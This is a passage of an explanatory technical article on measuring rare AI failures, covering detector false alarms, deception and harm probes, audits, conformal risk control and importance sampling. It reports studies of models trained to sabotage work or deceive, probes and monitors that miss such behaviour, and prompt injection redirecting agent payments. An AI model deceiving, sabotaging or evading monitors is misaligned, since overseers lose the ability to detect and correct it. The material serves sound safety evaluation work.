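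When a study has many automated labels, it is easy to overlook how few human labels support the correction for the labeller's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs, but the correction relied on 164 that people had also labelled. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The exact 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.7% to 9.0%. The study allowed for this uncertainty in its results, and a range this wide is tolerable when the quantity being measured is large, but it is too wide for measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000.

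### When false alarms outnumber failures

When failures are rare, most flags from even a good detector are false alarms. Suppose the company's assistant fails in 0.01% of conversations, and the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million conversations:

- 100 are failures, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them
- 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, or 0.94%.

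If a test had equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations, 99% of the same detector's flags would be real failures. This share depends on the mix of cases, so a figure from a balanced test does not apply to real use.

The company also could not use this detector's flags alone to estimate such a low failure rate. The detector would flag 1.0094% of conversations, compared with 1% if the assistant never failed. To attribute the difference to real failures, the company would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.009 percentage points, and measuring it that precisely would take over four million harmless conversations with reliable labels. The company could instead have people read the flagged conversations and identify the 95 real failures among them, but it would still need the detection rate to estimate how many failures the detector had missed.

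### Probes on new kinds of input

Many recent detectors are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

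A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at which it was measured. A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect few cases at the low false-alarm rates that real use requires. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes, with an AUROC of 0.979, caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%.

Performance can also fall sharply on unfamiliar inputs. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on new requests from the collections used in training. On harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the training data. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of harmless requests from an unfamiliar collection, so an overly strict threshold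 does not explain the misses.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to wording. When they replaced the harmful content of requests with innocent content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered requests. A larger test on familiar requests would have missed this and only narrowed the confidence interval around a detection rate that did not apply to other kinds of request.

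In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with a simpler signal, the model's own refusals. They tested 38 probes and related methods on 15 models, using 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. For a fair comparison, they set each method's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests that each method caught.

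| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, a published method that reads activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| A classifier that uses only the words of the request | 24% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply | 44% |

On familiar requests, the methods that read activations had all been nearly perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The 44% is less of an improvement than it seems, because much of the gain came from replies that were partly refusals but contained none of the phrases that Mishra and colleagues used to identify refusals. Activations just before the reply largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a method that reads them may miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

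Other results are more encouraging. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes failed on new writing styles after narrow training but reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 after training on varied styles. Given Zhang and colleagues' result, that figure alone does not establish a good detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results at that rate for AI agents that sabotage their tasks. For each agent tested, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. The largest gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes were much weaker on the smallest models and were still improving when the training data reached about 153,000 examples.

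Probes may also face harder kinds of deception than those in most tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that earlier probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside their training data. It describes a harder case, in which a model learned to deceive because training rewarded deception. In one of the paper's own experiments, two probes were perfect on held-out examples of the usual kind, but on a set of different examples, one scored 0.08 and the other 0.986. Engineers could not have used the usual test to choose between them.

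### Testing the whole procedure

Finding no failures means little if the test would also have found none in an unsafe model. Scientists check for this with a positive control, a case in which they know the effect is present. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits methods for changing a model's behaviour, argues that a negative result cannot be interpreted until the same test has succeeded on a positive control. A positive control also supplies the rate at which the procedure exposes an unsafe model, which is one of the two rates in Kaur's likelihood ratio.

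Planted outputs test only the detector, but an unsafe model tests the prompts, the judge and the reviewers together. The company could train a copy of its assistant to fail in about one conversation in 100 and run the same 400-conversation test on it. If every part of the test worked, there would be a 98% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding none would suggest that the prompts do not provoke the failures or that the reviewers do not recognise them. Reviewers should not know which model they are checking, because they may search harder if they expect failures.

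The control should also include cases without the problem. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models have already seen the questions in a benchmark, trains a model on 100 of the questions and leaves out another 100. Running the audit on both sets shows what it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

Anthropic has tried this approach on its own safety audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two versions without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

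In the control test, the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when combining thousands of results. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

With so few models, the audit's error rates remain very uncertain. It caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models, but the 95% confidence bounds still allow a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also had no training to hide their sabotage, and some stated their intentions openly. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to overt sabotage, and propose repeating the exercise with models that sabotage more subtly, conceal their aims or recognise when they are being tested.

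## How much risk remains after a detector has screened the outputs?

There are two ways to express the risk that remains after screening. The joint risk is the probability that an output is a failure and the detector passes it. The conditional risk is the probability that a passed output is a failure. Let *p* be the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The model fails with probability *p* and the detector misses the failure with probability 1 − *d*, so

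joint risk = *p*(1 − *d*).

The detector also passes harmless outputs, which make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of the total. Dividing the joint risk by the share of all outputs that pass gives

conditional risk = *p*(1 − *d*)/[*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The joint risk and the conditional risk are nearly equal when the detector blocks few outputs, but they differ greatly when it blocks many. With a failure rate of 1%, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the joint risk is 0.050% and the conditional risk is 0.051%. If a detector instead blocks 90% of outputs at random, its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 90%. The joint risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the conditional risk stays at 1% because random blocking doesn't change the failure rate among the outputs that pass.

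The company can bound its joint risk with results it already has. Its 97.5% bounds are 0.918% for the failure rate and 83.1% for the detection rate on planted failures so, with at least 95% confidence,

joint risk ≤ 0.918% × (1 − 0.831) ≈ 0.16%.

At one million conversations a day, at most about 1,550 failures would reach customers, compared with just under 7,500 without the detector. If the detector blocks few harmless conversations, the conditional risk has almost the same bound.

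This calculation assumes that the detector catches real failures as often as planted ones. If it catches only 20% of real failures, the bound rises to 0.918% × 0.80, or about 0.73%, which is barely better than the 0.75% the company could claim without a detector. A detection rate of 20% is plausible, since some of the probes that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on unfamiliar requests.

### When the model and the detector struggle with the same cases

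A detector may catch fewer real failures than planted ones because the inputs that make the model fail are also hard for the detector. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on prompt *x*, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the detector would miss that failure. If the two are independent for any given prompt, the joint risk is the average of *p*(*x*) · *m*(*x*) over all prompts, which equals

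(average of *p*) × (average of *m*) + covariance of *p* and *m*.

The covariance is positive when prompts with a high failure probability also tend to have a high miss probability.

Suppose 95% of conversations are in English and 5% are in a language that neither the model nor the detector handles well. In English, the model fails 0.1% of the time and the detector misses 5% of the failures. In the other language, the figures are 5% and 60%. Averaged over all conversations, the failure rate is 0.345% and the miss rate is 7.75%, and multiplying them gives 0.027%. The true risk that the model fails and the detector misses it is 0.155%, almost six times as high, because nearly three quarters of the failures happen in the language where the detector is weak.

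Nuclear engineers have the same problem with protection systems that have two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. Such a system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. It defines the difficulty of a demand, *θ*(*x*), as the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that teams might write for the task fails on it. Two programs by teams that never communicate fail independently on any given demand, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all demands, the probability of a joint failure is

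(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance in difficulty is never negative, so multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often both programs fail unless every demand is equally difficult. In one example from the review, 99% of demands never cause a failure, and the difficulty of the rest ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the demand is probably hard, and the other program then fails 64% of the time.

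A second channel still helps. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three program versions that voted on the output were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were worse than some single versions.

A detector resembles the model less than one program resembles another, because its builders use different methods for a different task. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one program is strong where the other is weak. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. With language models, there is also a reason to expect a positive covariance. A detector that reads activations just before the reply,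 like some that Mishra and colleagues tested, may miss the very requests that the model is willing to answer.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, still considers it not credible to assume that two software channels fail independently. However, an assessor who knows where one channel is weak can put a cautious bound on the chance that both fail together. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a reactor with fewer than 20 types of demand. They knew the hardware channel's failure rate for each type, but only the overall failure rate of the software in the other channel. Their method assigns as many software failures as possible to the type where the hardware is weakest, then to the next weakest, until it has used up the overall rate.

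The company could use the same method. Suppose its detector misses 70% of failures on a topic that makes up 0.3% of conversations, and 10% of failures elsewhere. If the overall failure rate is 0.918%, then in the worst case every conversation on that topic fails, and failures on other topics make up the remaining 0.618%. The joint risk is then 0.27%, compared with 0.09% from multiplying the average failure rate by the average miss rate. The bound is valid only if the model's failures and the detector's misses are independent within each topic.

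Testing both parts on the same cases gives direct evidence of how much their errors overlap. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) consider two channels with known failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and assume a uniform prior for the rate at which both fail together. In 10,000 test demands, the first channel fails ten times and the second five times. If none of these failures coincide, the median estimate of the joint failure rate is 0.005%, compared with 0.007% if the assessor had recorded only that the whole system never failed. If all five of the second channel's failures coincide with failures of the first, the median is 0.044%, compared with 0.0375% from the system's failures alone. The company could collect similar evidence by running its detector on the model's own answers to difficult requests and counting the harmful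 answers that pass.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Most detectors give each output a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it blocks the output or sends it to a reviewer. Researchers call this selective classification, because the system acts on some cases and declines to act on others. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system releases without review, and conditional risk is the failure rate among those outputs.

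A stricter threshold reduces coverage and usually reduces the conditional risk, but it can also raise that risk. If 900 of 1,000 replies pass and five of them are failures, the conditional risk is 0.56%. If a stricter threshold passes 500 replies and four of them are failures, the risk is 0.80%. The company could label a sample of replies and choose the threshold with the best result, but if it compares many thresholds, the best result may be partly due to luck.

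Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, correct for this luck by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis. The method needs a labelled calibration set, drawn independently from the same distribution as future outputs, a list of thresholds and a tolerated risk. Suppose the company tolerates a conditional risk of 1%, wants 95% confidence and has 1,000 labelled replies:

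1. Before looking at the labels, it puts the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest.
2. For each threshold, it calculates a p-value, which is the probability of so few failures among the passed replies if the true conditional risk were 1%.
3. It accepts thresholds in order as long as the p-value is at most 5%, and stops at the first one that is higher.

| Threshold | Replies passed | Failures among them | p-value | Result |
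|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 400 | 0 | 1.8% | Accepted |
| Second | 600 | 1 | 1.7% | Accepted |
| Third | 800 | 4 | 9.8% | Rejected |
| Loosest | 1,000 | 10 | Not needed | Not tested |

With at least 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted threshold has a conditional risk of at most 1%. The company can therefore choose the second threshold and send 60% of replies without review. Testing in a fixed order needs no correction for multiple tests, because an error can happen only if the first threshold with a risk above 1% is accepted. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would have required p-values of 1.25% or less, and all four thresholds would have been rejected. Without that correction, a threshold would still be rejected if it let through fewer than 299 of the labelled replies, even if none of them were failures.

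The joint risk is easier to control, because a stricter threshold can never let more failures through. For this kind of loss, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, need only one calculation. The input is a set of *n* labelled cases that are exchangeable with the next case, which means that every ordering of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. The company then chooses the loosest threshold for which

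(number of failures passed + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ tolerated risk.

The method guarantees that the probability of the next output being a failure that passes is at most the tolerated risk, averaged over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The added 1 in the formula counts the next case as a failure that passes. Since the next case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected loss cannot exceed their average. With 1,000 labelled replies and a tolerated joint risk of 0.5%, the company could choose the loosest threshold that passes at most four failures.

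When a guarantee holds only on average, individual calibrations can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines growths in images of the gut, and set the limit at missing 10% of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits had miss rates above 10%.

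For the company's test of 400 conversations with no failures, the formula gives 1/401, or 0.25%, for a threshold that blocks nothing. This is consistent with the 95% upper bound of 0.75% because the 0.25% is an average that includes calibration sets with failures, which would have led the company to choose a stricter threshold.

For a stronger guarantee, the company can require the upper confidence bound on the joint risk to be below the limit. With 1,000 replies, a limit of 0.5% and 95% confidence, the threshold could then let through at most one failure instead of four.

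The average guarantee does not cover the conditional risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to such losses.

Such guarantees hold regardless of how good the underlying model is (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). A company with a poor detector can still meet its limit by blocking more outputs, and it can always meet a limit on the joint risk by blocking everything. For example, Li (2026) reports in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* that a program for labelling cyberattacks met its error limit in one training run by never labelling an attack automatically, although this did not recur when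 Li retrained it.

Li therefore proposes a minimum coverage alongside the limit on the joint risk. If the joint risk is at most 1% and the system acts on at least half of all cases, the conditional risk is at most 2%. Li tested the threshold method with six language models, three sets of network alerts and four error limits. The measured joint risk was within the limit in 90.3% of the combinations, and on average the systems labelled 83.4% of attacks automatically and correctly.

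*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) states the same restriction for a program that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The guarantee limits the probability that an action is both harmful and allowed, not the share of allowed actions that are harmful. The program allowed no harmful actions in 1,890 simulated cases, but the guarantee also requires a correct map of cause and effect in the system the agent is changing.

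### When an average hides a bad group

A limit on the average risk can hold even when the detector misses every failure of the most dangerous kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent uses to send emails or make payments. A tool call has several fields, such as a recipient and a message. An attacker can change the recipient of a payment by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The paper counts a failure when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the detector lets the change through.

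One test used a single threshold to limit the average failure rate to 10% of fields. The measured average was only 2.9%, but the detector had passed every attacked field that determined a recipient or destination. The average stayed low because these target fields were a small share of the total and the many other fields were harmless. In the main set of tests, about 12% of fields were target fields. If all the failures occurred in target fields, an average limit of 1% would allow a failure rate of about 8% among them (1% divided by 0.12).

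They therefore apply conformal risk control separately to each kind of field, giving each its own threshold and limit. They tested this on recorded runs of six language models in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, using 20 random splits into calibration and test data. The table gives averages across the six models. "Tasks completed" is calculated as if the system rejects any tool call with a flagged field.

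| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| A threshold for each kind of field | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate thresholds stopped the attacks but also prevented most of the useful work. When the system replaced flagged values with trusted ones instead of rejecting the call, the agents completed 25.2% of tasks. The runs were recordings, so the tests could not show whether an agent would have found another way to finish a task after a rejection.

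Separate guarantees need enough calibration data for each group. With *n* cases in a group, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). Each model had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% limit. No calibration set had more than 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials, so the lowest possible limit for credentials alone was 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to pool credentials with target fields and commands. They observed no failures among credentials, but the 1% guarantee applies only to the pooled group. A separate 1% limit with 95% confidence would require about 300 credential fields, and the six models together had about 91.

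The guarantee for a group is also a joint risk, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. In these tests, attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields, so including the unattacked ones made little difference. If attackers targeted only 0.5% of such fields in real use, a detector that missed every attack would still meet a 1% limit. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this problem, since the limit then applies to the share of attacks that the detector misses. All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so they can fail if the mix of inputs changes.

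### Monitoring while the model is writing

A detector can also check an answer as the model writes it and stop the model partway through. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model scores the text after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold to limit false alarms, using both conformal risk control and the stricter method based on a confidence bound. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful conversations.

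Even with a fixed limit on false alarms, the number of failures the monitor catches depends on the scores. On one collection of harmful conversations, a scoring model trained for that kind of text caught nearly all the failures, while on the other, a general-purpose safety model caught less than 80%. On the mathematics problems, the simple monitors typically raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. More complex monitors found more wrong solutions but took longer.

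Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate can leave very different risks. Mistral-7B, one of the models tested, solved only 26% of the mathematics problems. With false alarms limited to 30%, monitors that used a dedicated scoring model caught more than 90% of its wrong solutions, while monitors that used Mistral's own word probabilities caught about 50%. If the false-alarm rate was exactly 30%, the conditional risk (the share of wrong solutions among those that passed) would be less than 29% with the dedicated model and about 67% with the word probabilities.

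Schirmer and colleagues describe an alternative that limits missed failures, but it requires labelled failures for calibration. With the company's 40 planted failures, conformal risk control could not guarantee an average miss rate below 1/41, or about 2.4%, and any guarantee would apply only to failures like the planted ones.

Checking some of the outputs that pass removes the dependence on planted failures. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use this idea to adjust thresholds during deployment. Their system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to an expensive but reliable checker, along with a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers. Without these random checks, a threshold that was too lenient could keep accepting wrong answers, and the system would have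 no data to correct it.

The company could have reviewers label a random sample of the conversations that its detector passes. This measures the conditional risk directly, whether or not the model and the detector tend to fail on the same cases. To support an upper bound of 0.16% with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to label about 1,900 passed conversations and find no failures.

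## How can failures too rare for a small sample be measured?

Ordinary random testing is inefficient for measuring rare failures because nearly every trial passes without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, takes about ten million trials. Testers need far fewer if they know, or can learn, where failures occur.

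### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to recover the original rate. As before, let *D*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in the original distribution and *p*(*x*) its per-prompt failure probability. The testers draw their inputs from a different distribution, *Q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*x*) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

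*r* = Σ *D*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · [*D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] · *p*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from *Q*, in which a failure on input *x* counts as *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) failures instead of one. This ratio is the weight of the input. After *n* trials,

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed trials)/*n*.

Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 0.1% of the company's conversations. The assistant fails on 2% of them and on nothing else, so its failure rate is one in 50,000. A random test of 10,000 conversations would find 0.2 failures on average. If the company instead draws half of its 10,000 conversations from dose questions, about 100 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.1%/50%, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, which is one in 50,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. A random test would need five million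 conversations to be as precise.

Conversations on other topics have a weight of 99.9%/50%, or about 2. A single failure among them would add 0.02% to the estimate, ten times as much as all the dose failures combined. A few failures with large weights can therefore dominate an estimate and make it unstable.

The method is correct on average only if *Q* can produce every input that can fail. Testers often ensure this by including some draws from the original distribution *D* in *Q*, a technique called defensive sampling. If 10% of the draws come from *D*, *Q*(*x*) is at least a tenth of *D*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 10.

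If every input either always fails or never does, the ideal *Q* gives probability only to the failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals *r*, so a single trial gives *r* exactly. But building this distribution requires knowing all the failures in advance, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Learning which inputs fail

Kim and colleagues tested a method that learns *Q* from the failures it finds. They took nine school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each trial, a model answered one problem several times, and the trial counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong.

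The failures were highly concentrated on particular input values. In one template, some of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when that fraction was 2/7. For example, the model answered 12 instead of 24 when asked for 2/7 of 84. In a recipe problem with a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had one cup, because the model started converting cups into teaspoons.

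Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which works like this:

1. Draw a batch of problems, with every value for each blank equally likely at first, and record which ones fail.
2. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If nothing failed, leave them unchanged.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution.
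5. Draw problems from the result and calculate the weighted failure rate and its confidence interval.

If the failure shares stay stable, the probabilities move about 65% of the way towards them after ten rounds. GPT-OSS-20B would therefore be tested on 2/7 far more often than on other fractions, and each failure on 2/7 would get less weight.

The saving depends on how concentrated the failures are. Concentration is the share of failures that would have to move to other values of the most affected blank to spread them evenly. The table shows Gemini's results with 16 answers per problem and 10% of the original distribution mixed in.

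| Template | Concentration of failures | Reduction in trials for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | none |
| 0 | 0.87 | 5 times |
| 2 | 0.91 | 11 times |
| 6 | 0.98 | 156 times |

The 156-fold reduction is exceptional. The largest reduction for any other combination of model and template was about 17-fold, and many were below threefold. Even for Gemini on template 6, the reduction almost disappeared when the model gave four answers per problem instead of 16. Taking the most common of many answers removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones, which are easier to learn. The method is therefore less promising for a chat assistant that answers once and fails unpredictably.

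Kim and colleagues also ran their tests as simulations, collecting 16 to 40 answers to each problem in advance and resampling them instead of running the models again. They reported the savings for the best settings among those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the true rate couldn't choose the settings this way.

The estimates could still separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. All three models were right more than 99.9% of the time on template 0, but Qwen's failure rate of 0.061% was 2.4 times GPT-OSS-20B's 0.025%. Some models had no failures on some templates, which left the cross-entropy method with no examples to learn from. For these cases, Kim and colleagues reported an ordinary exact upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million samples.

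### Sampling from a less safe copy

The same idea works for a single prompt when the rare event is a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues developed their version because asking once missed many requests that a model would sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of harmful requests harmfully when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

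To avoid drawing 10,000 answers to every request, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then has the weight

P(original model writes this answer)/P(altered copy writes this answer).

The testers can calculate the probability that the original or the copy writes a given answer by multiplying the probabilities that model assigns to the answer's tokens. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

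A copy that differs too much from the original makes the estimate worse, even if it produces many harmful answers. Small differences build up over a long reply. If the copy gives each of 300 tokens a probability 1% higher than the original does, its probability for the whole reply is about 20 times as high. The weights can then vary enormously between answers. Angell and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose among many possible copies, then used the chosen copy for all the requests.

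Estimates from 1,000 answers per request, drawn from the copy, generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across all the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for two milder problems, flattery and invented facts, in answers to ordinary but leading questions. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

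The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. It left out the 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary attempts. If one of the 10,000 answers was harmful, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so even a very inaccurate estimate could appear to agree. The method measures how often the judge flags an answer, and more efficient sampling does not correct the judge's mistakes. Building the copy requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders usually cannot apply the method to a commercial model.

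Estimates that need less computation let Angell and colleagues study how users' wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the model under test. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling with the highest-scoring rewordings soon produced harmful answers.

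A few wordings can therefore determine the failure rate for a whole topic. If users sent each of the 26 versions of the xenophobia request equally often, Phi-4 would fail at least 0.7% of the time, almost 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the model's failure rate across all wordings of the request. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the risk on unseen requests.

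### When the sampler misses a route to harm

Importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong answer when failures happen in more than one way. Suppose the company's assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 0.01% of conversations and leaks a private address in 0.1%, for a total failure rate of 0.11%. The engineers know about the dangerous doses and build a sampler that produces one in half of its conversations, but produces an address leak in only one in a million.

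In a test of 1,000 conversations, the engineers see about 500 dangerous doses. Each has a weight of 0.01%/50%, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 0.01%, with a 95% interval from 0.0094% to 0.0106%. The true rate is eleven times as high, but the engineers can't tell from the data, because there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 conversations contains a leak.

The estimate is still statistically unbiased, because its average over all possible tests is exactly 0.11%. About one test in 1,000 would contain a leak, which would have a weight of 0.1%/0.0001%, or 1,000, and would raise the estimate to about 100%. But the company runs only one test and almost certainly gets 0.01%.

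Defensive sampling limits the weights but does not reliably reveal the missing route. If 10% of the test came from ordinary conversations, the test would include about 100 of them, and there would be a 90% chance that none contained a leak. The company would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, as many as in a test without importance sampling.

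An upper confidence bound has to allow for routes to failure that the sampler has not found. If 10% of trials are drawn from ordinary conversations, a route that accounts for a share *s* of real conversations has at least an *s*/10 chance of appearing in each trial. If it does not appear in 1,000 trials, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that *s* is below 3%, whereas 1,000 ordinary conversations would have given a limit of 0.3%. Importance sampling makes the estimate of known failures more precise but protects less against unknown ones, because it leaves fewer trials for other conversations.

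*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems. It describes a method for calculating an upper bound on the failure rate of vehicles and robots. The method learns the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, focuses some tests on the likely failure region, and draws the rest from normal operation. It then calculates the bound from the weighted results. In simulations of one car following another and of a drone in flight, the bounds were tighter than those from ordinary sampling.

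DNV states that such a bound depends on a realistic simulator and the right description of normal operation. Those conditions are easier to meet for a car than for a chat assistant. Testers can systematically vary a car's distance and speed, but it is hard to list all the ways users might phrase a request, let alone estimate how often they use each one.

### Events rarer than one in 100,000

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of research for language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They named the problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate, for a given model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. One reason to want such estimates is that a model might behave well in tests and badly only when its input contains signs of real use. A broad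 enough distribution would include some such inputs, though perhaps very few.

Wu and Hilton tested tiny models with one, two or four layers (current models have dozens) on inputs made of randomly chosen tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the next one. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely have produced the event.

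They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search with weights.
- Activation extrapolation never needs to see the event. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 recordings into more than four billion artificial ones, but the method is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

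Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and the extrapolation method that recombines activations also did better than ordinary sampling. The version of importance sampling that adjusts each token's probability separately worked best on the smaller models. It can miss the most important inputs when a failure depends on a combination of tokens, for example when the last two must be the same. A version that can account for such combinations did better on the larger models.

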